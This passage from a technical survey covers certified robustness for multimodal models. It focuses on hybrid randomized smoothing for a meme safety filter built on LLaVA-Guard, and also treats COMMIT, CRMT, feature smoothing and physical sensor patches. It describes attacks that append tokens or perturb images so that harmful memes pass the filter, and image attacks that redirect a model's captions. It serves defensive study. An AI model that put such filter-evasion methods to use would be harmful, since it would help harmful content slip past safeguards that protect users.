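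Streams in less carefully matched material probably overlap less. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested 14 models on 273 questions from three existing collections. Human checkers confirmed that the three streams together contained the answer, but did not require each stream to contain it. The tests damaged streams instead of swapping them. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on clean inputs, fell from 84.2% to 78.9% when large parts of the sound were removed, 73.6% with heavy visual noise and 72.6% when many words were deleted. The model did not fully recover the lost information from the other streams, although a better model might have.

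Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with lightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Anyone estimating robustness from tests therefore cannot assume that the most heavily damaged input is the worst case. Kang and colleagues do not establish why the models behaved this way.

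## Joint smoothing of text and images in a safety filter

A caption and a picture that are each harmless can insult someone when they appear together. Such memes lack the redundancy that voting over streams relies on. Delattre and colleagues (ICML 2026) use hybrid randomized smoothing to certify a safety filter for these memes against an attacker who makes small changes to both the caption and the picture.

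The filter labels each pair of text and image "safe" or "unsafe", and the attacker tries to get an unsafe pair labeled safe. Within the corruption budget, the attacker may change up to d text tokens and move the image by an l2 distance of at most ε. In the main experiments the attacker may only append tokens, as in attacks that add a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request.

The defender makes noisy copies of each text-image pair. In each copy, the defender replaces each text token, with probability β, with a different one drawn at random from the vocabulary, and adds Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel. A separate denoising network cleans up the image before the base model classifies the pair. The filter answers "unsafe" if the share of copies classified as unsafe, p_A, exceeds a threshold τ. A certificate proves that p_A stays above τ after any attack within the budget.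 It protects only "unsafe" answers, so an attacker may still be able to make the filter flag a harmless pair.

### Two valid certificates and a successful attack

Proving that a filter's answer survives d changed tokens with the image fixed, and a change of distance ε to the image with the text fixed, does not prove that it survives both changes at once. A very small model shows why. Its text is a single symbol, a or b, and its image is a single number. The clean input is a with the number 0. The noise swaps the symbol in 10% of copies and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to the number. The base model answers "safe" only if a copy has the symbol b and a number above 1. The filter answers "unsafe" if more than half of the base model's answers are "unsafe".

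| Input | Copies with b | Copies above 1 | Unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: a, 0 | 10% | 15.9% | 98.4% |
| Text changed: b, 0 | 90% | 15.9% | 85.7% |
| Image moved: a, 2 | 10% | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Both changed: b, 2 | 90% | 84.1% | 24.3% |

The clean share of 98.4% is enough for each certificate separately. With the text fixed, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified distance of 2.15, more than the 2 that the attacker needs. With the image fixed, even the worst base model that fits the clean vote would still give 85.7% unsafe verdicts after the symbol changes. Both proofs are correct, but an attacker who makes both changes gets the input past the filter.

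Each proof starts from 98.4% and lets an attack on a single stream use the whole margin above one half. A valid joint proof has to subtract what the attack on the text has already used. The defender can first lower the share to 85.7% to account for the text attack, then apply the Gaussian formula to that lower share, which reduces the certified distance from 2.15 to 1.07. This calculation is sound because the Gaussian formula holds for any base model, including one with random text noise built in. It is too pessimistic because it assumes different worst-case base models for the text and the image, while a real attacker faces the same model for both.

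### One worst case for both streams

Hybrid randomized smoothing finds the single base model that is worst for the combined attack. The likelihood ratio γ of a copy is the probability that the attacked input produces it, divided by the probability that the clean input does. The noise in the two streams is independent, so the ratio of a copy with text z_1 and image z_2 is a product:

γ(z_1, z_2) = γ_1(z_1) × γ_2(z_2).

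In the small model, γ_1 is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for copies with a and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for copies with b. For the image,

γ_2 = exp((εu − ε²/2) / σ²),

where u is how far the copy lies from the clean image in the direction of the attack.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the worst-case base model outputs "unsafe" on the copies with the lowest ratios γ. With text alone, many copies share the same ratio, and the worst-case model may have to output "unsafe" on only some of them. The image noise removes these ties because γ_2 varies continuously. The worst-case model therefore outputs "unsafe" exactly when γ is at most a single cut-off t.

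The main theorem of Delattre and colleagues turns this into two formulas. The cut-off is the only value of t for which the worst model matches the clean vote:

p_A = Σ P(z_1 | clean text) × Φ(ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ_1(z_1))).

The smallest possible share of unsafe verdicts after the attack is then

V = Σ P(z_1 | attacked text) × Φ(ε/(2σ) + (σ/ε) ln(t/γ_1(z_1)) − ε/σ).

Both sums run over all texts that the noise can produce. V does not increase as ε grows, so a proof for the full distance also covers smaller image changes.

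In the small model, suppose the attacker changes the symbol and moves the number by 1. The equation for the cut-off is

0.9 × Φ(0.5 + ln t + 2.197) + 0.1 × Φ(0.5 + ln t − 2.197) = 0.984,

and its solution is ln t = 2.70. The worst share is V = 0.1 × Φ(4.39) + 0.9 × Φ(0) = 0.55, so the filter still answers "unsafe". The certificate extends to a distance of 1.14, slightly further than the 1.07 from the two-step calculation. At a distance of 2 the worst share is 23.7%. The base model in the table had 24.3%, so it was already close to the worst possible.

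For a real filter, certification takes four steps:

1. Run the base model on N noisy copies and calculate p_low, the lower Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of unsafe verdicts.
2. Sort the noisy texts into groups with the same ratio. The ratio depends only on how many of the d attacked positions match the clean text and how many match the attacked text. For eight tokens there are 45 groups, and they are the same whichever tokens the attacker chooses.
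3. Find the cut-off t by trial, with p_low in place of p_A. Numerical errors are rounded in the direction that can only shrink the certificate.
4. Calculate V and issue a certificate if it exceeds τ. Repeating this for other values of d and ε shows which combined budgets the same votes can certify.

The method suits any mixture of discrete and continuous data. Delattre and colleagues first checked it on census records that combine numbers with categories. The certificates reached a distance of 1.9 for over 30% of the records when no category was altered, but none reached beyond 0.75 when two were.

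### How far 10,000 copies can reach

The meme experiments use 10,000 copies, 99% confidence, β = 0.25 and τ = 0.000046. Even if the filter gives all 10,000 copies the same verdict, the lower bound on p_A is only 99.954%, which severely limits the text budget.

A clean text and an attacked one rarely produce the same copy unless the noise replaces all d attacked tokens, which happens with probability β^d. This is 25% for one attacked token, 1.6% for three and 0.1% for five. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the noise almost never turns a clean token into the attacker's token by chance, so random replacement is hardly better than masking. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* compared the two with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the same p_A, and the certified budgets were equal in 11 of 12 cases.

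For masked tokens, the theorem reduces to a closed formula for the certified image distance:

ε = σ × [Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p_low)/β^d) − Φ⁻¹(τ/β^d)].

The table shows the largest distances that could be proved from 10,000 unanimous verdicts at these settings, calculated from the formula with σ = 1 and rounded down. The last column uses the two-step calculation.

| Attacked tokens, d | Distance from the joint theorem | Distance from two separate steps |
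|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 | none | none |

The joint theorem gave only a small gain in the two-symbol model, but here it at least doubles the distance. The text budget is limited to five tokens with or without the theorem. Few real inputs reach that limit, because p_low must exceed 75% for one token, 98.4% for three and 99.9% for five. For five tokens, at most two of the 10,000 copies can be judged safe.

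### Four hundred memes

The base model is LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that classifies content according to a written safety policy. Delattre and colleagues built the test set from Hateful Memes, a public collection in which many captions are offensive only next to a particular picture. They removed every caption that LLaVA-Guard classified as unsafe without the picture. They then used an image-editing model to erase the writing from the pictures and kept the 400 pairs in which the picture was safe alone but unsafe with its caption.

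| Method | Average image distance | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Noise on the text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

Hybrid smoothing thus protects both streams and gives up only about 6% of each separate budget. But these averages do not describe a single joint budget, because the distance of 3.76 is for just one appended token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest text budgets. In another test at the same β and σ = 1, the average distance at each pair's largest text budget was 3.21.

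The averages also cover only 100 of the 400 memes, each with a certificate from at least one of the methods that protect the text. If the other 300 have no certificates, the hybrid averages over all 400 are about 0.94 for the image and 0.77 tokens for the text.

Certified accuracy against a joint change of three appended tokens and an image distance of 0.5 is 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more appended tokens, almost no inputs have a certificate, even if the image barely changes, as would be expected from the requirement of near-unanimous verdicts.

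More text noise raises the text budget but leaves fewer pairs with a certificate. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the average budget grew from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens, while the share of pairs with a certificate fell from 82% to 59%. With β = 1, the noise replaces every appended token, so the text an attacker adds has no effect on the filter. The 41% of pairs that still had a certificate then had an average budget of eight tokens, the largest tested. All these percentages are multiples of 1/17, rounded, so the comparison may have used as few as 17 pairs.

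A safety filter sometimes needs to take appended text into account. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* points out that a few added words telling a chatbot not to answer can make a harmful request harmless. A very large certified budget for appended text can therefore mean that the filter ignores relevant text.

### Appending a word is easier to survive than changing one

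The certified text budget is much smaller if the attacker may change any token. The average falls to 1.02 tokens for text-only smoothing and 0.33 for the hybrid method, so at most a third of the pairs in that test have a hybrid certificate against one changed token. Often no valid certificate could exist, because changing one word can change the filter's answer, as when "hate" replaces "love" in one meme's caption, "Look how many people love you".

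A second problem is that defending against changes anywhere in the text requires adding noise to the whole caption, which destroys much of its meaning. A defense against appended text alone can leave the original caption free of noise. The table shows the percentage of unattacked pairs that the smoothed filter classified correctly, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Text noise falls on | Image noise, σ | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 |
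|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended tokens only | 0.5 | 95% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| | 1.0 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| The whole text | 0.5 | 92% | 75% | 34% | 3% |
| | 1.0 | 89% | 68% | 33% | 2% |

Accuracy without noise is 100%. At the main setting of β = 0.25, protecting against appended tokens therefore lowers clean accuracy by six to nine percentage points, and protecting the whole text lowers it by about two thirds.

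The version that leaves the original text intact requires the defender to know where that text ends. In a real attack, the filter receives the caption and the added tokens as one string, but the noise must still start where it would have without the attack. A platform could ensure this by storing captions in a separate field. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* assumes that the defender does not know the boundary. Its text-only defence leaves the first ten tokens intact and adds noise to everything after them, including the rest of the original request.

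Certifying one pair takes about 500 seconds on an H100 data-centre GPU, compared with 156 seconds for image-only smoothing. The hybrid method is slower because it tests several text budgets. Nearly all of the time goes into running LLaVA-Guard, and the certificate calculation takes less than a second. More efficient processing cuts the time by about 30% without changing the certificates. A variant that takes all its samples at once needs only 44 seconds, but in one comparison it lowered the average image distance from 2.07 to 1.55 and the average text budget from 1.48 to 1.23 tokens.

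### Why hiding parts of a meme fails

Delattre and colleagues ran their MMCert-style test on about 100 memes that LLaVA-Guard flagged when complete. The test sampled text tokens and image patches, and it certified none of the memes at any sampling rate they tried. Using smaller image patches did not help, nor did keeping the text or the image whole while hiding 80% of the other.

A caption and picture may be offensive only because of the combination of one word and one object. If each survives in half of the copies, both survive in a quarter. If the label depends on two words and two patches, all four survive in about 6%.

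The comparison favours the hybrid method in several ways. Wang and colleagues trained their base models on ablated inputs, while this test used the same LLaVA-Guard as the hybrid experiments. The sampling scheme also hid parts of the caption, which the hybrid method left intact in its main experiments. Replacement noise over the whole text also destroys most of the joint meaning, as the accuracy table shows. The average share of unsafe verdicts was 12% when half the elements remained visible. A hundred memes with that average cannot all have shares below 0.000046, so the threshold for the sampling scheme must have been much higher than for the hybrid method.

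Lowering the threshold would not have allowed the average meme to be certified. If each copy keeps a share k/n of both streams, an attacker who alters one element can change that share of the verdicts, so the share of unsafe verdicts must be larger than k/n to guarantee that the filter still flags the meme.

| Share of elements kept | Average share of unsafe verdicts | Share needed against one altered element |
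|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0% | more than 50% |
| 20% | 5.6% | more than 20% |
| 10% | 3.3% | more than 10% |
| 5% | 1.8% | more than 5% |

A few memes well above the average might pass, but the conclusion holds for most. Gaussian noise preserves more of the joint meaning because it slightly obscures every part of the picture instead of removing some parts completely.

### Harmless pairs and the threshold of 0.000046

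With this threshold, the filter calls a pair unsafe if LLaVA-Guard judges more than about one in 21,700 of its noisy copies unsafe. Delattre and colleagues describe this as conservative, and it is for catching harmful content, but a harmless pair passes only if LLaVA-Guard almost never misjudges a noisy copy of it.

The number comes from text-only experiments with a different detector in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. For each prompt in a set of ordinary chatbot prompts, Chen and colleagues ran their detector on 100,000 noisy copies. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies as harmful, the true probability that it flags a noisy copy of that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence. They used the same prompts to choose the threshold, and they state that the result does not establish a general false-alarm rate of zero.

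The threshold for pictures with captions has no comparable support. Delattre and colleagues checked that Gaussian noise alone does not cause unsafe verdicts, but they give no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs. Their clean-accuracy figures do not provide one either, because the accuracy of 100% without noise suggests that the test contained only pairs that LLaVA-Guard already flags.

Clearing a harmless pair would also take more than 10,000 copies. Four unsafe verdicts among 10,000 copies are enough to prove that the share exceeds the threshold of 0.000046, but having no unsafe verdicts only proves that the share is below 0.00046, ten times the threshold. Proving that it is below the threshold takes about 100,000 copies, or well over an hour per pair at the speed of the default run.

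A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but most of the guarantee depends on keeping the threshold low. With β = 0.25, the clean and attacked inputs share about a quarter of their copies after one token is appended, so a majority threshold of 0.5 could not certify even one token. In the text-only experiments, where the attacker could change any token, the average budget fell from 1.63 tokens to 1.11 at a threshold of 0.001 and to zero at 0.1. Delattre and colleagues expect their results to stay qualitatively stable when the threshold changes, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

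The certified image distances also depend on the low threshold. Without an attack on the text, the certified distance is σ × [Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(τ)], and with σ = 1 the threshold alone contributes 3.91. A pair therefore reaches the average image-only distance of 3.99 with a lower bound (p_low) of only 53% on its rate of unsafe verdicts. With a majority threshold, the same votes would certify a distance of 0.08.

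An attack experiment on 20 pairs supports the same conclusion. The attacker alternated between improving the appended text and adjusting the image. Delattre and colleagues interpret their figures as showing that this raised the probability of a safe verdict to about 74% within the certified budgets. A majority vote would have let such pairs through. On this interpretation the certificates held, because breaking one requires a safe probability above 99.995%. However, the attack estimated the probability from 1,000 copies, which is too few to confirm a value that high even if every copy was judged safe.

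### Inputs outside the guarantee

Pairs that are harmful only in combination are rare in broader collections. Delattre and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 1,680 samples from MM-SafetyBench, a set of risky requests with matching images, and only 126 (7.5%) were of this kind. On these, the average certified budgets were 3.62 tokens and an image distance of 3.37 without any new tuning, so the results carry over to a second collection. Most of the remaining samples could be classified as safe or unsafe from the text or the image alone.

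The image budget covers only faint changes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a distance of 3.76 allows a change of about two and a half brightness steps out of 255 in every colour value. Brightening the whole picture by three steps exceeds this budget, yet the meme stays just as offensive. Cropping the picture or adding a thick border changes it far more. The certificate does not cover such edits, and an attacker does not need to hide them from a human viewer.

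The guarantee also does not cover replacing the whole picture. No other method could certify this case either, because each caption in the test set is harmless on its own, and pairing it with a suitable new picture makes an ordinary harmless meme.

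## Certificates for small changes: COMMIT, fusion margins and feature smoothing

Certificates that limit the number of altered elements don't cover an attacker who changes every element slightly. Joint smoothing covers such changes to a picture and its caption. Three other schemes also limit how much the input changes, but not how many elements change. COMMIT certifies object detectors for cars, the fusion-margin method derives a bound from the weights of a fusion classifier, and feature smoothing protects the image features that a multimodal language model uses.

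### COMMIT: a car that turns or changes distance

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. The attacker controls one number, either the angle of the car in front or its distance, and both sensors record the car in its new position. Turning a car by 30 degrees changes many pixels by a large amount, so the l2 distance is far too great for an ordinary smoothing certificate. COMMIT therefore divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1 degrees, which each change the input only slightly.

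At each step, the defender makes 1,000 noisy copies of the scene at one angle, adding Gaussian noise of strength σ_x to the pixels and σ_p to the LiDAR point coordinates, but none to the angle. The detector computes a confidence score for the presence of a car in each copy, and the smoothed detector outputs the median score.

Let M_x be the largest l2 distance between the image at any permitted angle and the image at the nearest tested angle, and let M_p be the same for the LiDAR points. At any angle in the range, the median confidence is at least as high as the lowest q-th percentile found at the tested angles, where

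q = Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

For example, suppose both noise strengths are 0.25, M_x is 0.15 and M_p is 0.20. The two terms under the root are 0.36 and 0.64, which sum to 1, so q = Φ(−1), or 15.9%. If at least 84.1% of the copies at every tested angle have a confidence of 0.8 or more, the median confidence is at least 0.8 at every angle in between. Dividing by σ_x and σ_p puts brightness and metres on a common scale and lets the defender choose a different noise level for each sensor.

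The distances M_x and M_p depend on infinitely many angles, but the defender can check only some of those angles. Huang and colleagues assume that, within a small enough step, no two angles produce inputs further apart than the two ends of the step do. They could not prove this, but it held for randomly chosen pairs of simulated images. The assumption could fail if a narrow bright object is visible past the car only in the middle of a step. The certificate relies on this assumption and also carries the usual statistical risk.

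The detector must also locate the other vehicle, which it does by predicting a box with seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the angle. COMMIT bounds each number from above and below with the same percentile method, then calculates a lower bound on the IoU, which is the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the volume they cover together. It uses the smallest possible box for the shared volume and the largest for the total, and lets the centre and angle vary over their full intervals. A real prediction is unlikely to be at its worst in all seven numbers at once, so the bound can be much too low.

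### Fusion against single sensors

Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. They certified 62 scenes for rotation and 62 for distance. The scenes had cars of three colours, and some included buildings and pedestrians. The camera images were only 64 by 87 pixels. One certificate for the full rotation range required 600,000 noisy copies and holds with 95% confidence.

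The first figure in each table cell is the share of scenes in which the detector provably reports the car with at least 0.8 confidence. The second is the share in which the IoU provably exceeds 0.5. Without an attack, all four undefended detectors score 100% on both measures.

| Detector | Rotation up to 10° | Up to 20° | Up to 30° | Distance 10–11 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 76% / 0% | 65% / 42% | 27% / 0% |
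| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 89% / 100% | 50% / 69% | 50% / 53% | 68% / 79% | 61% / 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 55% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

CLOCs, which merges the candidate boxes of a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, is the only detector with any guarantee for the box over the full range of angles or distances. But for rotations up to 20 degrees, LiDAR alone certifies the box in every scene, while CLOCs does so in only 69%. The camera-only detector also certifies the car's presence in more scenes than CLOCs at 20 and 30 degrees. FocalsConv, the other fusion detector, always finds a rotated car but has no guarantee of locating it. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to how it combines the two sensors, and that its poor results when the distance changes may be due to a heavy dependence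 on image features.

The table does not show how often both guarantees hold for the same scene. For CLOCs at 30 degrees, 31 scenes have the first and 33 have the second, so between two and 31 of the 62 scenes have both.

Huang and colleagues also searched for the worst-case rotation by testing angles 0.01 degrees apart. For CLOCs, the share of scenes in which the smoothed detector still found the car equalled the certified share at every range of angles, so no proof could have certified a larger share. For FocalsConv at distances of 10 to 12 metres, 97% of cars were still detected in the search, but the proof covered only 5%. Smoothing reduced the share of cars that CLOCs found from 100% to 66% with rotations of up to 15 degrees, but raised it from 3% to 50% at 30 degrees.

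The defender needs sensor data for every tested angle to compute a certificate. A simulator can produce this data, but a car on the road receives only one view of the scene. The defender can therefore use COMMIT to test a detector before deployment, but not to check whether a moving car's current input is safe.

The guarantee also assumes that both sensors record the same car in the same position. If an attacker replaces the camera image with one from another street, the combined input matches no permitted angle or distance, so the certificate does not apply. Adding replaced images to the permitted set would not help, because M_x would become so large that q would be practically zero, however accurate the LiDAR data were.

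### A bound from the margins of two streams

In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-Modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) use the structure of the classifier instead of noisy copies. Each of the two streams has its own encoder, a network that turns the input into a list of features. A final linear layer sums both streams' contributions into a score for each class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

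Let y be the correct class and j a rival. Three quantities describe how stream m affects the contest between them:

- The margin ζ_m is the distance of the stream's features from the boundary at which this stream alone would favour neither class.
- The weight c_m is the amount by which the lead of y over j changes when the margin changes by one unit.
- The Lipschitz constant τ_m is the largest change in the margin that an input change of l2 distance 1 can cause.

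With a constant β for the difference between the two classes' fixed offsets, an attack that makes the classifier prefer j must move the input by at least

R = (c_1 ζ_1 + c_2 ζ_2 + β) / √((c_1 τ_1)² + (c_2 τ_2)²).

The numerator is the lead of y over j on the clean input. Moving stream m by a distance d_m can reduce this lead by at most c_m τ_m d_m, and the root accounts for the most damaging way to divide a fixed total distance between the streams. The certified distance for the input is the smallest R over all rival classes. If the attacker can change only stream 1, the denominator is c_1 τ_1.

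Suppose the lead is 10 and the products c_m τ_m are 3 and 4. The square root of the sum of their squares is 5, so the classifier withstands any joint change of less than 2. An attack on one stream alone needs a change of at least 3.3 in the first stream or 2.5 in the second. If the products are 1 and 12 instead, the joint bound and the bound for the second stream alone both fall to about 0.83. The bound for the first stream alone rises to 10, but this doesn't help when the attacker can choose the second.

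Ordinary training tends to produce this imbalance because it favours the stream that is easier to learn from. Once that stream classifies most training examples correctly, the model learns little from the other, whose margin stays small and adds little to the lead. The preferred stream also gets a large weight. If its features are sensitive to small changes in the input, its product of weight and sensitivity dominates the denominator.

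### Training for larger margins

Yang and colleagues use the bound to design a training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). In an ordinary classifier, the margins and the weights come from the same matrix, so improving one can worsen the other. CRMT separates them by giving each class in each stream a unit vector, at right angles to those of the other classes, and a separate number a that sets how much the stream counts for that class. A similar bound holds for this design, with a in place of the weights c.

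Training then has two steps. The developer first trains the whole network with the usual classification loss plus a term that enlarges the smallest margins, which mostly belong to the neglected stream. The developer then freezes the encoders and class directions and adjusts only the numbers a to raise the average certified distance on the training data. One round of both steps was enough for a considerable gain.

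The table shows accuracy on three video datasets. Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound combine pictures with sound, while UCF101 combines pictures with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the input in the most harmful direction. It could change both streams, up to an l2 distance of 0.5.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds: clean | attacked | UCF101: clean | attacked | VGGSound: clean | attacked |
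|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3% | 26.8% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 49.6% | 5.6% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 46.8% | 78.9% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 72.8% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 40.9% |
| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 60.2% | 53.8% | 41.4% |

Unlike the voting schemes, CRMT raises clean accuracy, because the model uses the neglected stream better. Its effect on robustness is less consistent. On UCF101, CRMT alone hardly helps against the attack, and adding it to adversarial training gains at most half a percentage point on UCF101 and VGGSound.

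CRMT most clearly improves robustness to attacks on the preferred stream, which on Kinetics-Sounds is the sound. With ordinary training, accuracy was 11.0% under an attack of distance 1.0 on the sound alone and 61.6% under the same attack on the pictures. CRMT raised these figures to 32.7% and 68.2%, which narrowed the gap but left the model more vulnerable to attacks on the sound.

Yang and colleagues prove only the formulas for the bound. They measure accuracy under attack in tests and tabulate no certified accuracy. To issue a certificate, a developer would need a proven upper limit on the Lipschitz constants, which take a lot of computation for a deep network. An estimate based on sample inputs could be too low, which would make the certified distance too large.

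The formula also assumes that each encoder receives only its own stream, but in many transformers the streams exchange information much earlier. Yang and colleagues extend the bound with constants for each stream's effect on the other's margin, but they applied only the first training step to the transformer in their main experiments.

The CRMT experiments did not test replaced streams; the closest one removes a stream completely. Without sound, accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 23.0% after ordinary training and 59.1% after CRMT. Without pictures, the figures were 48.0% and 56.0%. A false soundtrack can do more harm than a missing one because it can support a wrong class. The bound would cover such an attack only if the clean lead were greater than c_m τ_m times the distance between the genuine and false soundtracks. The training does not ensure this, so in practice there is no certificate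 against replacement.

Balanced training also cannot supply information that a stream lacks or that the model fails to extract. On Food101, a dataset of food photographs paired with text, accuracy without the text was 5.0% after ordinary training and only 7.6% after CRMT.

### Keeping image features similar

In a multimodal language model, an encoder turns the picture into features, and a language model uses these and the user's text to write an answer word by word. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker changes only the picture, and they certify the features rather than the answer.

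The defender scales the features to length one and averages them over copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of strength σ. Cosine similarity measures how closely two sets of features agree. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let S be (1 + C)/2, where C is the average similarity between the features of the noisy copies and those of the clean picture. For any attack of l2 distance at most ε, the similarity between the averaged features of the attacked picture and the original features of the clean one is at least

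2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that this value is positive. S lies between 0 and 1, like the vote share in Cohen and colleagues' formula, and the same argument limits how fast it can fall as the picture changes.

With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.9, S is 0.95. The guaranteed similarity is 0.75 for an attack of distance 0.25 and 0.48 for one of distance 0.5.

Existing encoders rarely give such stable features because their developers did not train them on noisy pictures. Xia and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged but add a small denoising network before it and a second network after it to correct the features. They tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5. For CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on pictures with captions, the share of photographs with a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 at distance 0.25 rose from 3% to 94%. This share fell to 37% at distance 0.5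 and to below 1% at 0.75. The best encoder, SigLIP 2, reached 56% at distance 0.5.

In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 0.5 allows every colour value to change by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies but do not describe a confidence bound for it, although they use one for the ordinary smoothing method in their comparison. If the estimate of S is slightly too high, the certified distance will also be too high.

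### From similar features to a fixed answer

The bound on feature similarity does not guarantee that the generated text stays the same. A cosine similarity of 0.5 still allows an angle of 60 degrees between the clean and attacked features. Within that range, a language model could generate a different sentence, and a change in one early word can alter everything that follows.

It can fix an answer chosen from a known list by similarity. Suppose the features have a similarity of s_A with the best entry, A, and s_B with a rival, B, while the two entries have a similarity of ρ with each other. A stays ahead of B as long as the attacked features keep a similarity to the clean ones above

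√(1 − (s_A − s_B)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

For example, if two captions have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with a picture and 0.8 with each other, the threshold is 0.997, so a guarantee of 0.5 or even 0.9 would be too low.

When CLIP had to choose among 50 classes with a specially trained final layer, clean accuracy was 95.9% and certified accuracy at distance 0.25 was 79.0%, the same as for ordinary smoothing. When it had to choose the right caption from the COCO collection, clean accuracy was 56.1% and certified accuracy at the same distance was at most 17% at every noise level tested. Many COCO captions are nearly alike, and a language model's possible answers include far more near-duplicates.

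Xia and colleagues think that smoothing the complete model takes too much computation and that its word-by-word output is too difficult to certify. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also describes end-to-end certification of fusion and text generation as an open challenge.

For language models, the evidence therefore comes from attack tests. One attack, FOA, changes a picture so that the model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. On 100 pictures, feature smoothing reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 1% for OpenFlamingo and from 94% to 6% for LLaVA-1.5. The share of acceptable captions under attack rose from 1% to 57% for OpenFlamingo and from 1% to 65% for LLaVA-1.5. Without an attack, the smoothed models reached 78% and 92%, which suggests that many attacks failed to produce the attacker's caption but still prevented an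 acceptable one.

None of this improvement is certified. The attacker could change every colour value by up to 16 brightness steps, which amounts to an l2 distance of up to about 24 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. At the noise level used in these tests, σ = 0.25, the encoders guaranteed a similarity above 0.5 for almost no photographs, even at distance 0.5. The theorem also describes the exact average of the features, but the models averaged only eight noisy copies, which kept the time per picture below one second.

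Other attacks were more effective. With σ = 0.5, only 5% of photographs kept a similarity above 0.5 at distance 8 when the attacker pushed CLIP's features away from the original. In a classification test with LLaVA, doubling the permitted change to 32 brightness steps raised FOA's success rate from 0.2% to 24% and lowered accuracy from 87% to 35%.

If the attacker replaces the whole picture, the change is far larger than the certificate covers, and the encoder correctly produces features of the new picture. If the attacker replaces the text instead, the picture's certificate still holds because the encoder doesn't process text. The image features stay the same, but the language model may now be answering a different question.

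## How real attacks on sensors compare with the certified budgets

Researchers have attacked driving systems with printed patches, specially shaped objects and false sensor signals. Most of these tests used recorded data or simulators, and a few used printed objects and real sensors. These tests show how much of the input a physical attack changes and how many sensors it reaches, so the attacks can be compared with the certified budgets.

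### Patches of thousands of pixels

In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) used patches to hide objects from detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR. In one simulator test, they put patches of three sizes on a vehicle and recorded the confidence score that the detector DeepInteraction gave it. A score below 0.3 counts as a missed vehicle.

The table shows how large some of these patches would appear at the resolution of KITTI, the road images on which Wang and colleagues tested MMCert. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a flat object one metre wide appears 72 pixels wide from 10 metres away.

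| Patch | Distance | Pixels in a KITTI image | Share of the image | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m × 1 m | 5 m | 20,700 | 4.5% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 1 m × 1 m | 15 m | 2,300 | 0.5% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 1 m × 0.5 m | 10 m | 2,600 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 1 m × 0.5 m | 15 m | 1,150 | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 m × 0.5 m | 8 m | 2,000 | 0.4% | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 m × 0.5 m | 10 m | 1,300 | 0.3% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

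Every patch that hid the vehicle covers at least 2,000 pixels on this scale, and every patch that failed covers 1,300 or fewer. Cheng and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of affected pixels is the critical factor. They also printed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch and laid it on the road. From 7 metres away, it would cover about 12,000 pixels of a KITTI image, or 2.6%.

MMCert can certify at most 35 altered colour pixels at this resolution, and the smallest successful patch covers nearly 60 times that many. At 8 metres, 35 pixels cover a square less than 7 centimetres wide. A patch one metre square would have to be about 120 metres away to fit within the limit. The defender could raise the limit by keeping fewer pixels in each copy of the image, but certifying 2,000 altered pixels would mean keeping only about 160 of the 465,750 colour pixels.

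Certified distances are also too small to cover such attacks. A patch that changes every colour value in 2,000 pixels by half the possible range moves the image an l2 distance of about 39, while the average certified image distance for the memes was 3.76.

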